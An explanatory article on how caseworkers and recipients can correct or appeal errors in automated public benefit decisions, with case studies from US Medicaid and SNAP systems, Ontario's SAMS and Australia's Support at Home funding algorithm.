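# Caseworker override and appeal in automated public benefit decisions

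## How automated benefit decisions are made and who can change them

Public agencies use software to decide who gets a benefit, how much each person gets, how much care a disabled person receives and whether someone owes money back. Such a decision is automated when software produces the result, whether by fixed rules or by a statistical model. A caseworker is the front-line official who handles a person's claim, and an assessor is a caseworker who measures care needs. When the result is wrong, a caseworker may correct it or the recipient may contest it.

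The law requires some benefit programmes to use software. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires each state to run a computer system for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). The system must either determine eligibility and calculate benefits, or validate the eligibility worker's calculations.

Most of the systems discussed below apply fixed rules, such as "if gross income is above the limit, the household is ineligible". Some use statistical models, which estimate something about a person from patterns in past cases.

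### One claim from data entry to payment

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) examines the file of a person in San Diego County who lived alone and lost CalFresh benefits, California's version of SNAP. The person's gross income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), above the limit of $2,082.00.

A benefit claim starts when the claimant reports their income, rent and household members, either online or to a caseworker who enters them. At this point the caseworker can check the income entered against the payslip.

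Agencies also get facts through data matching, which compares their records with another body's to find discrepancies. A person still has to find out why the records differ. The Santa Clara County handbook page *Integrated Clear Fraud Detect Sys* describes the county's procedure. When a discrepancy affects the benefit, a worker checks whether the county already had the information. If it did not, the system generates a task for a caseworker to follow up on the household's current income. If it did, the county may be at fault for not acting on a change the household had reported.

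Then the rules engine, the part of the software that applies the programme's rules to the data, adds the two incomes and compares the sum with the limit. Nobody steps in while it runs, because the analysts and programmers who shaped this stage did their work before the claim arrived. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, uses two older works to trace how judgement moved from officials to designers. Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that front-line officials make the real social policy, because they decide how much attention and leniency each person gets. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis showed in 2002 that computerisation moves this judgement to the people who design the system. An official could soften a written rule for one claimant, but on Dedyaev's account a coded rule softens only when someone redesigns the system. That is a little too strong,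 since many systems let staff replace a result, though the rule stays the same for everyone else.

The result next appears on the caseworker's screen, and in many systems nothing happens until the caseworker accepts it. The Kansas Department for Children and Families (DCF) told staff in a May 2024 bulletin not to accept and save a wrong result in the hope that the help desk could correct it later. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch municipality where caseworkers formally have the final say over Avola, a rules engine for welfare eligibility. One participant in the study, a legal adviser at a civil society organisation, pointed out that the city's public description of Avola could not show the conditions under which caseworkers make that final decision. They might be short of time, and might have to justify each departure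 from Avola to quality-assurance staff. These pressures could push them to accept its result, as could automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

In some US states, an experienced colleague reviews a caseworker's work before any benefits are paid. The reviewer sends cases with mistakes back to the original caseworker, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). Agencies cannot check every case, so many use a statistical risk model to rank them. The ranking shows reviewers which file to open, but not where in the file to look for any mistake. In one state, reviewers who checked only earned and unearned income needed less than five minutes per case. Such a check would catch a mistyped wage but miss a child left off the household record.

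Finally, the agency issues or stops the payment and sends a notice, which is often how the recipient first learns of the decision. The San Diego notice gave the reason as "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". This identifies the test the person failed but omits the income and the limit that were compared. A recipient needs both amounts to spot an error in either.

After payment, the agency can audit cases for errors. State SNAP administrators draw a random sample of households each month, and state auditors re-examine the files and interview the recipients again. The sample includes only households receiving benefits, so the person in San Diego would not have been in it once the benefit stopped.

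### Three kinds of error and their remedies

In a hypothetical version of the San Diego file, the true unemployment benefit was $1,095.30 and somebody misplaced the zero. The true gross income would then be $1,823.41, which is $258.59 under the limit. This would be a data error, with the rule and the code both correct. The remedy is input correction, which means changing the data and running the software again, so the decision still comes from the software. For example, when entries about long-term care conflict, Kansas DCF tells workers to cancel out of the result, correct the entries and run the eligibility calculation again.

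A caseworker who has the evidence and can edit the field can fully correct an error like this. Correcting it is harder when the wrong figure comes from another body's database, because the next match may bring it back. State auditors who check SNAP cases use a separate code when the agency acted on incorrect federal match data that it had no duty to verify. As Chohlas-Wood notes, they record the discrepancy but leave it out of the error count, so the state's error rate does not change even though the household still has the wrong amount.

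Software can also apply a rule that differs from the one in the statute. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, gives an example from French family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. One article exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap, but an online benefits simulator missed this exemption in its 365-line calculation. The Catala team found the discrepancy when it coded the same law independently and compared the two programs. The simulator only produced estimates, but the same error in a payment system would reduce or refuse the benefit of every such family above the cap, however carefully caseworkers entered their data.

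A programmer has to fix a miscoded rule in the software. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) lists the places where a fault can enter: between the policy's intent and the business requirements, between the requirements and the code, and where the code meets existing data. A caseworker cannot fix faults in any of these places. They can only report the fault and correct the case at hand, and the next household with the same facts gets the same wrong result.

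The last kind of error can occur even when the data are accurate and the code works as specified. Suppose that a benefit depends by law on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the agency orders its programmers to use income averaging, which spreads annual earnings evenly over the year's pay periods. Someone who earned $2,000 in each of the first thirteen fortnights and nothing afterwards earned $26,000 for the year, which averaging records as $1,000 in each of the twenty-six fortnights. The program does what the agency asked for, but it shows income in thirteen fortnights when the person had none. A help desk can't fix this, because the remedy is a change of law or policy, which has to come from the legislature, the agency's leadership or a court.

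A lawful rule can also be unsuitable for some people, and the policy itself may then allow exceptions. *Director's Exceptions* sets out Santa Clara County's process for General Assistance, a cash benefit. The caseworker submits a form with verification, prepares the case for an override and issues the correct amount outside the system. The caseworker carries out the exception under authority granted by the policy.

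Official statistics capture some of these kinds of error better than others. The causes that SNAP auditors can record include "data entry and/or coding error", "computer programming error" and "policy incorrectly applied". The list has no separate entry for an unlawful policy that staff and software applied correctly.

Whether a system uses fixed rules or a statistical model matters most when the data are right but the result is disputed, because a reviewer can check a fixed rule by comparing the code with the statute or doing the calculation by hand. If the data are wrong, someone can correct the entry and run the software again with either kind of system. The US Social Security Administration gives its staff a worksheet for computing payments when its system cannot, for example because the data are incomplete. Staff can also use the worksheet to explain to a claimant how they arrived at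 an estimate (SSA, 2024).

A model does not allow such a line-by-line comparison. The risk model that Chohlas-Wood tested takes in household size, income, deductions, shelter costs and a few other facts, and outputs a probability. A case with a high score may contain no error even when the model is working properly. If the score only selects files for a human check, the result may be no more than an unnecessary check. If an agency uses a model to set a benefit or a care level, the recipient has to argue from their own circumstances that the estimate does not fit them. To correct the estimate, someone must decide the case again on the evidence or change the model.

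### Six ways to change an outcome

The San Diego file with the misplaced zero also serves to separate terms that agencies often run together.

The simplest case is correcting an input. When the caseworker replaces $1,950.30 with $1,095.30 and reruns the calculation, the software then calculates that the person is under the limit.

Now suppose the caseworker has entered the right figure, but a software fault keeps adding the old one to it. An override replaces the software's result on a human's authority, so the caseworker sets the benefit directly. In Kansas DCF's manual for one medical programme, the worker enters the beneficiary, dates and amounts, selects "Administrative decision" as the reason, checks and accepts the new record, and then produces the notice by hand. Overrides can lower a payment as well as raise it. For example, SSA (2000) tells staff to use a function called "force due"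 when the system would otherwise pay a state supplement that is too high.

A workaround is an unofficial or manual step that makes the software produce the right result without repairing the fault. The caseworker might delete the unemployment benefit and lower the wages until the total is correct. The person gets the money, but the file now contains false information. Kansas DCF warned its staff not to change a date of birth to get coverage approved, and told them to use the approved workarounds in the user manual instead. Birth dates that differ between the eligibility system and the state's other benefit records cause errors that disrupt the person's benefits. A changed entry is an input correction if the new value is true and a workaround if it is false. Agencies use these terms less strictly, and staff in Santa Clara County count an override as a workaround when it serves until the fault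 is repaired.

In an internal review, or reconsideration, the agency that made the decision examines it again. The recipient sends written proof of the $1,095.30, and an official compares it with the file. In an appeal, the recipient takes the same proof to a body outside the original chain of decision-making, such as a tribunal or a hearing officer. The real San Diego case reached an appeal hearing, and the figures above come from the hearing record.

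Suppose the agency had also demanded repayment of earlier benefits because of the inflated income. It could grant a waiver, which is a decision not to collect a debt that remains legally owed. The person would keep the money, but the agency would not have to admit that the debt was wrong from the start, and the false income would still be on file.

### Correction from inside and from outside

Officials use the inside route when they correct an input, override a result or use a workaround without waiting for a challenge. The outside route consists of internal review and appeal, which the recipient has to start. Both routes work only if someone notices the error, has the authority to change the result and can make the change in the system, and if the change lasts.

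Recipients know their own income but often don't know what figure the software used, and caseworkers who can see that figure may have no reason to doubt it. In the Dutch study, an employee of the municipal ombudsman raised the possibility that out-of-date government records could feed into Avola. From this, the researchers constructed a hypothetical case of a wrongful refusal that no caseworker catches. Old decisions are even harder to check. CalSAWS, the eligibility system that Santa Clara County uses, enters automatic comments for some automated changes. According to the county's page on *Case Documentation*, those comments leave out the basis for the eligibility determination, so a later reader depends on caseworkers' notes.

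A person can have authority over a benefit decision but be unable to change it in the software. A Kansas worker who sees a wrong result is instructed to submit a help desk ticket rather than devise a fix. A hearing officer may have full authority to decide the case, under legal standards that vary by country, but still need someone at the agency to enter the new result in the software. If the software cannot accept that result, staff need a way to pay outside the system. Santa Clara County has one and requires workers to record the reason and the amount for auditors.

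A caseworker's correction can be lost the next time the software calculates eligibility. *Transferring Cases Pending GadWIN Ticket Resolution*, a Santa Clara County page, covers cases that are waiting for a software repair. Repairs can take a long time if the local help desk has to pass the fault on to the statewide project, so the caseworker provides benefits in the meantime by using an override or paying outside the system. Whenever anyone reruns the eligibility calculation, the worker must enter the override or outside payment again, or the case reverts to the previous result. The county has workers flag these cases because someone else may open the file next. If staff enter a successful appeal as an override, it would run the same risk of being reversed.

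Dedyaev calls an effective appeal procedure the only built-in way to change the direction of a punitive system, because it makes the agency bear some of the consequences of its own errors. Otherwise, in Dedyaev's view, change has to come from courts, legislatures or scandal. But appeals can change a whole system only if somebody looks at what they have in common. In the Dutch municipality, complaints about a decision go back to the caseworker handling the case, and De Troya and colleagues suspected that nobody pools them to look for patterns. In the municipality's own impact assessment of Avola, they found a question about which error metrics it used. The answer was that errors did occur but were too marginal to quantify.

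## Why caseworkers cannot fix errors they find in eligibility software

In June 2023 a hearing officer in Texas gave the state ten days to restore a disabled woman's coverage. She had been in a programme that pays Medicare premiums and charges for people on low incomes, until an automatic update of the income limits moved her to a less generous one. Agency staff agreed that the update was a mistake. One of them had filed an IT ticket to reinstate her, but it was still pending, so the staff member asked her attorney to go ahead with the hearing. For months after the order, staff told the attorney that computer problems were preventing them from restoring her coverage. The woman paid some bills herself and put off a surgical consultation. She got her coverage back in November.

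The attorney's account appears in Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), which three advocacy groups sent to the US consumer protection agency to support a complaint against the consulting company Deloitte. If the account is right, the benefits agency accepted that the woman was entitled to the coverage, but its staff could not get the software to provide it.

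By 2024, twenty-five US states had awarded Deloitte contracts for eligibility systems, according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems*. In April 2023, 53 million people in those states were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's national human services division, said the states own the technology, direct its operation and make the policy decisions. "They're not Deloitte systems," he said. This division of responsibility can delay repairs, because a state and its contractor may first have to agree on whose error it is.

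### Locked fields, missing functions and permissions

Colorado's system assembles its notices from standard messages that caseworkers cannot edit or combine, so a caseworker who spots a contradiction in a letter cannot correct it. State auditors found in 2023 that some letters told the same person both that they qualified for Medicaid and that they did not. More than 15,000 other people might have received contradictory letters. Colorado's Medicaid agency told KFF Health News that it had rewritten most of its letters by the end of June 2024.

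Other fields cause trouble because staff must fill them in. In November 2014, Ontario switched on its Social Assistance Management System (SAMS), which runs on IBM's Curam software. About 11,000 staff use it to serve some 900,000 people. SAMS required a school name for every child in a family, even those too young for school, so caseworkers typed "fake school". They also made up addresses for homeless clients. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *SAMS* (2015) classed these as design flaws, which would remain even after programmers had fixed every defect.

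Sometimes the software lacks the function a worker needs. From the summer of 2023, Colorado was ending coverage for disabled people in long-term care programmes because staff had not processed their paperwork in time. When advocates asked the state to pause the terminations, an official answered in February 2024 that the system could not do this and that adding a pause would take substantial work. The state then tried a workaround, but a system update scheduled some of the same people for termination anyway. About 6,000 people lost coverage at the end of February and roughly as many a month later, according to figures that Upturn and its partners attribute to the agency.

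Agencies also restrict which screens and files each worker can change, with good reason. The Ontario auditors found that any caseworker could open any of the 900,000 client files and change the person's benefits or bank account number. The ministry had tried to limit caseworkers to their own caseloads and believed it had succeeded, until caseworkers showed the auditors that they could still open other files. A working limit would reduce the risk of fraud, but a caseworker who found an error in a colleague's file would have to pass it on instead of fixing it.

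### Automatic updates and shared databases

The Texas woman lost her coverage again in January 2024. An attorney for the agency explained that Medicare sends the state information about recipients and the system updates their cases automatically. The automatic update ended her coverage without anyone having to open her file, whereas the Santa Clara County overrides lapse when someone reruns a case.

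The Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System (TIERS) also closes cases without any action by a caseworker. It denies a case if the renewal form has not arrived within 30 days of the mailing, according to the state handbook quoted in *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*. The National Health Law Program, Upturn and the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed this complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2024. They allege that TIERS ends coverage even for people who did send their documents, because it does not reliably recognise what they submitted. Smith called the allegations "without merit", and the FTC confirmed only that it had received the complaint.

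Part of this charge has firmer evidence. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in July 2024 that federal Medicaid officials had found that about 100,000 eligible Texans lost coverage because of system errors. In some cases the system ended coverage without processing a renewal form the person had returned. The report does not show whether Deloitte or the state caused the errors.

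Caseworkers also have to contend with links between programmes, because work on one benefit in a shared system can disturb another. TIERS handles 64 types of assistance, including food, cash and medical benefits, and more than 10,000 people use it each day. In a federal trial, a Florida woman testified that a call-centre supervisor had warned her that renewing her food assistance would probably end her pregnancy-related Medicaid again. The system could not automatically keep that coverage open, so a worker had to do it by hand, and the last one had not. She was considering giving up the food assistance.

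In Ontario, fixing a defect in SAMS could duplicate corrections that caseworkers had already made. Suppose SAMS had paid someone $570 a month when the right amount was $600. Once programmers fixed the defect, SAMS would recalculate the past months and report a $30 shortfall for each. But the caseworker might have already noticed the error and paid the missing money by hand. An automatic adjustment would then pay it twice. If SAMS had overpaid instead, the adjustment would recover money that the caseworker had already dealt with.

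By the time of the audit, these recalculations had produced about $140 million in errors, with $89 million in potential overpayments and $51 million in potential underpayments. The ministry could not tell how much of that total caseworkers had already corrected. It suspended all the adjustments and planned a manual review but had no start date for it. The auditors warned that some underpaid clients may never get their money. The $140 million is a poor measure of the harm because it includes errors that caseworkers had corrected and leaves out every defect that programmers had not yet fixed.

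### Help-desk tickets

A caseworker who cannot correct a result reports it to a help desk. Ontario's help desk received 12,500 calls in the first month of SAMS and almost 30,000 by July 2015. The people answering at launch had no working knowledge of the system. Most wrote down the problem and forwarded it to the ministry, which still had 11,500 calls to review when the auditors finished their work. Many caseworkers stopped calling because they found it pointless, and the ministry then had no way of learning about the defects they encountered. A fall in calls could therefore mean that the software was improving or that staff had given up on the help desk.

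Employees in New Mexico's benefit offices reported problems with ASPEN, the state's Deloitte-built system, more than 37,000 times from January 2017 onward, an average of 80 each working day. Many workers can report the same fault, so this is not a count of separate faults. Some errors caused eligible people to be denied benefits, and others caused overpayments. In one fiscal year, the state was due to pay Deloitte up to $773,361 a month for handling tickets and maintaining the software. State officials denied that the software was a problem, and Deloitte declined to comment.

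Even a prompt answer from the help desk may not help the applicant. Eligibility workers in Colorado described a woman with a high-risk pregnancy who applied for Medicaid in August 2024. The system denied her application and gave no reason. Her caseworker looked for the cause and filed a ticket, and the help desk replied that the problem was known and a repair was due in October. In the meantime she had no coverage and could not see her specialists. The workers told her story in a video that a state legislative committee played at a hearing that September.

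Workers may also know of far more faults than the public does. The National Health Law Program and its partners rely heavily on emails that Texas agency employees sent in 2023 under the name "Concerned Staff". In one from August, the employees listed over 20 active system issues and wrote that about 68,000 people had wrongly lost coverage in May. Those people got it back on 5 August. The employees also wrote that the insurance plans serving Medicaid members were often the first to notice a fault. An insurer can see many members lose coverage at once, whereas a caseworker sees one denied application at a time. The emails are unsigned, so their claims remain allegations, although the federal finding of 100,000 wrongful terminations makes the general account more credible.

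### When the state does not accept that there is a fault

A ticket leads to a repair only if someone at the agency agrees that the software is wrong. In Michigan, whether the state's system, Bridges, is wrong has been disputed for at least two years. In 2024 a disability organisation told KFF Health News that Bridges routinely failed to recognise certain disabled adults as eligible for Medicaid, but a state spokesperson said there were "no issues" with the system.

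In September of that year, a lobbyist for mental health providers emailed a senior state official to say that people who had long received Medicaid because of a disability were being moved automatically into Plan First, a limited programme that covers services such as birth control. The state asked Deloitte for a change, and since January 2025 Bridges has checked every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. A state spokesperson said the change was "not to correct system errors". NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a KFF Health News investigation from July 2026, reports that the state had denied any problem with Plan First until reporters produced the lobbyist's email.

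The same investigation describes the case of Marie Noon, a disabled woman who applied for Medicaid in August 2025. Michigan's Freedom to Work programme is for disabled people with jobs, and for some disabled applicants Medicaid should count only half of their earnings. The state told Noon in a September notice that she was not disabled and earned too much. When she phoned, the workers she reached did not know about the programme. She paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her in January 2026.

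Noon's attorney, Anastassia Kolosova, believes that Bridges failed to register the disability although the state already had the information. She says her organisation hears of two or three such denials a month, and that she could not get a meeting with officials to find out why. Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and the state said it knew of no widespread problem with how Bridges handles disability. The later approval supports Noon's claim that the denial was wrong, but it doesn't show the cause, because a fault in the code and a worker's failure to record the disability would have produced the same notice. Neither Noon nor her attorney could tell which it was without access to the code or the case record.

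### Change requests

Once a state accepts that the software needs work, the contract determines who pays. If the software doesn't do what the state ordered, it has a defect, and Deloitte says it repairs defects without a change request. If the state wants the software to do something different, it submits a change request. Deloitte estimates the hours, the two sides negotiate, and the state pays. The two sides can disagree about whether a problem is a defect. In Florida, a state official called one fault a glitch. A Deloitte manager testified that it was not a defect, although Deloitte repaired it without charge. Kentucky paid for a repair that its spokesperson said addressed a "limitation of the system rather than technical issues".

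Jamie Perkins, who worked to make Colorado's Medicaid letters clearer, told reporters that the state was paying Deloitte to fix problems Deloitte had made. She left in 2021, when many of her fixes were still not in the system. Colorado says its contract now sets out what happens when the contractor causes a problem, and a contract amendment gave the state a $5 million credit towards additional work. Tennessee raised its ceiling for change orders from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. A state spokesperson said Tennessee does not pay to fix vendor errors and that the money went on modernising the system and meeting new federal requirements.

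Contracts also cap the hours or the number of updates a state can use in a year. Florida sets aside 12,600 hours, but Deloitte first estimated that rewriting the state's termination notices would take roughly 28,000. Georgia had 35 change requests in 2023, which Deloitte expected to take more than 104,000 hours, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. Georgia says its changes followed new federal and state policies and improved how the system works. Texas has a years-long waiting list for changes. The state considers how many people a fault affects when deciding what to fix first, which is sensible but can leave a rare error unfixed indefinitely.

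Smith disputes that repairs have to be slow. He said some changes take a day and others a month, and that Deloitte is often not the cause of delays. He also said each state's system is custom-built, so a repair made in one state cannot simply be copied to another. That is reasonable, but Tennessee's system started from components of Georgia's, so at least some of their code has a common origin.

The federal government pays 90% of what states spend on developing Medicaid eligibility systems and 75% of the cost of running them. A state therefore pays only a small part of the cost of a repair that qualifies for this funding, and its annual cap on hours may limit repairs more than the cost does. The Deloitte manager in Florida acknowledged under cross-examination that extra hours bring the company more revenue. This shows that Deloitte can profit from changes, but not that it delays repairs to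 do so.

Ontario had similar trouble with a different supplier. Serious defects in SAMS took an average of 40 days to fix, and only Curam's consultants had the skills to fix them. The consultants spent 44% of their time on serious defects and the rest on enhancements, one-off requests and training ministry staff. Some billed the province for correcting their own mistakes. IT World Canada's *Ontario government, IBM smacked for bungled software project* reported that IBM, when asked about the audit, said it would be inappropriate to discuss client contracts. To rely less on a contractor, a state needs staff who know the system. Michigan's auditors found in 2010 that the contractor had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run Bridges independently. The state says it can do so now.

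### From discovery to release

Beverly Likens lost her Kentucky Medicaid coverage in June 2023, partly because of an error in the state's Deloitte-run system. The error also blocked her new online application. After a lawyer helped her, the state quickly reinstated her benefits.

The software took much longer to fix. In September 2023 officials told a legal aid group that they had submitted a change order, which several parts of Kentucky's health agency have to vet, negotiate and approve. The state released the change in two phases. The first, in April 2024, fixed the problem ten months after Likens lost her coverage, and the second followed in July. The request cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours of work. Until April, anyone without a lawyer who had the same problem depended on a caseworker who recognised it and knew a way around it.

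Georgia took more than twice as long to repair a fault known as Defect 21068, which it identified on 29 April 2022. The system was miscalculating how much to recover from families who had received too much in food or cash assistance, and in some cases it took a family's entire benefit. Federal rules limit how much of a SNAP household's benefit a state can take for this purpose. The fault might have affected more than 25,000 cases, according to an early report. Programmers installed a fix on the weekend of 17 February 2024, but it did not correct the recovery amounts in existing cases. The state needed a separate change request to run a one-time update across all the affected cases, with a target date of 1 March.

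Florida extended Medicaid after childbirth from two months to twelve in 2022 and told its workers that the system would apply the new period automatically. In April 2023, state officials discovered that the system sometimes ended coverage after two months. They told caseworkers to enter the pregnancy again with the same dates. Deloitte's manager testified that the company changed the software in April or May 2024, about a year later. According to Upturn and its partners, the change only displayed the date the pregnancy had ended, as a reminder to caseworkers, who still had to keep the coverage open by hand.

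### What workarounds cost

Caseworkers keep benefits going out during these delays, and Ontario's auditors recorded how much work that takes. The ministry had 27 workarounds ready when SAMS started and wrote another 59 by the end of December 2014. Caseworkers devised more for defects the ministry did not know about. SAMS rejected one client because it mishandled a past one-day jail stay, and correcting this took 17 steps. A pregnancy benefit took 25 steps, and restoring addresses that had not transferred from the old system took 34.

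This work took time away from clients. At one office, appointments fell from 612 in May 2014 to 325 in May 2015, and at another from 862 to 500. Caseworkers attributed most of the drop to SAMS. Two offices cannot represent the province, but *SAMS workers’ survey charts decline in service quality for social assistance recipients*, published by the caseworkers' union, CUPE, reports that 97% of respondents also said SAMS left them less time to meet clients. CUPE was campaigning against the system, so its figure is best read as support for the appointment counts. Municipalities also reassigned specialist staff, such as those who help clients obtain child support, to deal with SAMS.

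Workarounds make decisions less consistent because the result depends on which office or worker handles the case. ASPEN failed to deduct utility costs when it calculated emergency food assistance, which made very poor applicants look better off than they were. Some New Mexico offices told staff to correct the calculation by hand. Others never mentioned the error, and workers in at least one office said managers had told them not to correct it.

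Workarounds can also hide the original fault. The most common one in Ontario was to pay a client's whole monthly amount as an "undefined benefit", with no record of how much was for rent, heating or anything else. The ministry had meant this as a last resort, but by the end of July 2015 caseworkers had used it almost half a million times, for a total of about $130 million. The missing breakdown makes it harder to check whether each payment was right, and harder for a later caseworker to understand the file.

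The ministry accepted all of the auditors' recommendations. It said it had dealt with more than 90% of the priority issues that staff and municipalities had identified, and credited front-line workers with keeping up the service. By October 2015 SAMS had processed seven million payments, according to IT World Canada. The auditors agreed that the system had improved since launch, but they still counted 771 serious defects at the end of July, out of 2,353 found.

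Because a workaround prevents the immediate harm, an agency can leave the fault unfixed for years. Texas had 45 active workarounds in 2023, one of them almost 14 years old, according to records KFF Health News obtained. Deloitte wrote in its Texas contract that workarounds let operations continue without affecting clients' benefits, and that reducing their number was a top priority. A state spokesperson acknowledged that a complex workaround can slow a decision. In 2017, federal Medicaid officials demanded that New Mexico produce a plan to end the extensive use of workarounds in ASPEN.

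### New rules in the same systems

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 US tax and spending law, tightens eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP, so states have to change their systems to verify facts such as employment. They are paying Deloitte, Accenture, Optum and other companies millions of dollars to do it. The SNAP restrictions began to take effect in 2025, and the main Medicaid provisions start in late 2026, generally after the November elections. NPR cites projections that roughly 7.5 million people will lose Medicaid by 2034 and another 2.4 million will lose SNAP. These projections cover the law as a whole and do not estimate losses from software errors.

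Many of the new Medicaid restrictions exempt disabled people, so the software has to record correctly why each person qualifies. This kind of classification went wrong for Noon, whose notice said she was not disabled. An applicant in her position could fail a test that the law does not apply to them, and a caseworker who saw only the failed test might have no reason to suspect an error in the disability record. If the caseworker did find the error, the repair would have to wait for programmers who also had to add the new rules to the software.

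Colorado already had an estimated 57 projects waiting in 2024, and Deloitte expected them to take between 175,000 and 250,000 hours over two years. Ontario faced a similar conflict in 2015 and suspended a new employment benefit, due that April, so that the ministry could concentrate on fixing SAMS. American states have less freedom to delay new policy because Congress has set the schedule.

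## Care assessments in which the assessor must accept the algorithm's result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in Australia's home-care programme has set how much the government pays towards an older person's continuing help at home. The assessor who interviewed the person must accept the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. The software has a working override button, but assessors have no legal authority to use it on this ongoing funding. Their position differs from that of the caseworkers in Texas and Ontario, who were allowed to correct a wrong result but were hindered by their software.

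The Support at Home programme covers services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help. These figures come from Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story.

### From interview to funding level

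The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that an assessor completes while interviewing the older person. Officials told a Senate hearing, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, that an assessment of complex needs can take up to three hours and that assessors do about 24% of all assessments by phone. The tool contains 11 clinical instruments, which the assessor uses as the case requires. In a 2023 trial, the instruments included tests of mobility and cognition, and scales for incontinence and depression.

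The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the calculation. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

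Suppose two widows both need help to shower. One has a daughter who comes every morning and the other has nobody, so they differ at the second layer. If the widow without help also has a condition that complicates her care, the third layer may separate them further. The algorithm then assigns each woman a Support at Home level, assigns her a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or finds her ineligible for ongoing home support.

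The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers of the algorithm but omit the third layer's regression equations, which weight each factor and combine them. Someone with a copy of the Rules could therefore work through only the first two layers by hand. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, but the third layer is closer to a statistical model. An official argued in October 2025 that independent experts could still examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That may be true for an expert who has the equations, but an older person who wanted to check their own result did not have them.

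Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, told the Senate hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. An assessor might note that a client's husband, who does all the lifting, is about to have an operation. This cannot change the funding unless one of the structured questions also captures it. Independent senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or priority. Atkinson replied that an assessment was "more than just a level of care or priority".

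A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. A single complaint cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that even a correct funding level may not be enough, because someone whose condition is getting worse may need a different level by the time the money arrives.

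### An override button with restricted uses

An assessment delegate, not the assessor, checks the completed assessment and formally decides the funding level. Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, which section 81-10 defines for each level. The department concluded that these criteria leave no room for judgement. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, it said that section 81-10 did not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level different from the IAT's result, so the assessor had to accept the level the tool produced.

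Pocock asked what the delegate was for in that case. Atkinson said the delegate checks that the assessor has completed the tool properly. She said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately describe the person. The delegate can therefore question an answer but cannot reject a result that follows from accurate answers. Officials could not tell the hearing how many times delegates had challenged an outcome.

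The override button stayed on the screen because assessors needed it for other kinds of care. The algorithm only sorts people for ongoing home support, and some people need something else. An assessor can still override the result to recommend:

- short-term restorative care, which aims to help someone regain abilities
- end-of-life care at home
- transition care, for people leaving hospital
- residential care, if the assessor is not also recommending ongoing home support.

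The updated assessment manual told staff not to use the override button to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4. The software did not block such changes, but it prompted assessors for a reason whenever they overrode a result, and the department planned to check these overrides regularly from 1 November. If an organisation's assessors used the button outside the guidance, officials would raise it as part of managing the organisation's contract, although they promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. The Audit Office puts the value of the five-year assessment contracts at $1.5 billion, so an organisation that wanted to keep its contract had good reason to discourage the forbidden overrides.

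The papers also include prepared answers to questions that assessors might ask. One question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors should consider using the culturally appropriate instruments in the tool. Another question was how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors had lost the ability to exercise clinical judgement. The answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors used clinical judgement when they completed the tool, and that the department would keep monitoring and updating it.

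The department sent out the new manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. According to HelloCare (2026), assessors had been told that they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the group that worked on the tool's design, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. Officials told the Senate that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If so, it made the decision well over a year before many assessors learned of it.

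### The case for consistency and the objections to it

Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division, told the Senate that "the old system wasn't working". Under the previous programme, Home Care Packages, assessors had wide discretion, and people with similar clinical needs could receive very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Pugh also argued that some people had received more than they needed, citing $4 billion in unspent package funds.

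The uneven approvals are the stronger part of this case. Some jurisdictions may have older or sicker applicants, but only a very large difference in need would explain such a gap. The figures do not show which jurisdictions assessed need correctly, though. Assessors in the 60% areas may have been too generous, or those elsewhere too strict.

Unspent money is weaker evidence of over-allocation. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the unspent balance at $4.2 billion, or around $14,000 per person. People may have had more than they needed, but they may also have been saving for a bad year or unable to find a provider. When critics later raised a $1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year, Aged Care Minister Sam Rae blamed a shortage of provider capacity, which could also explain some of the older balance.

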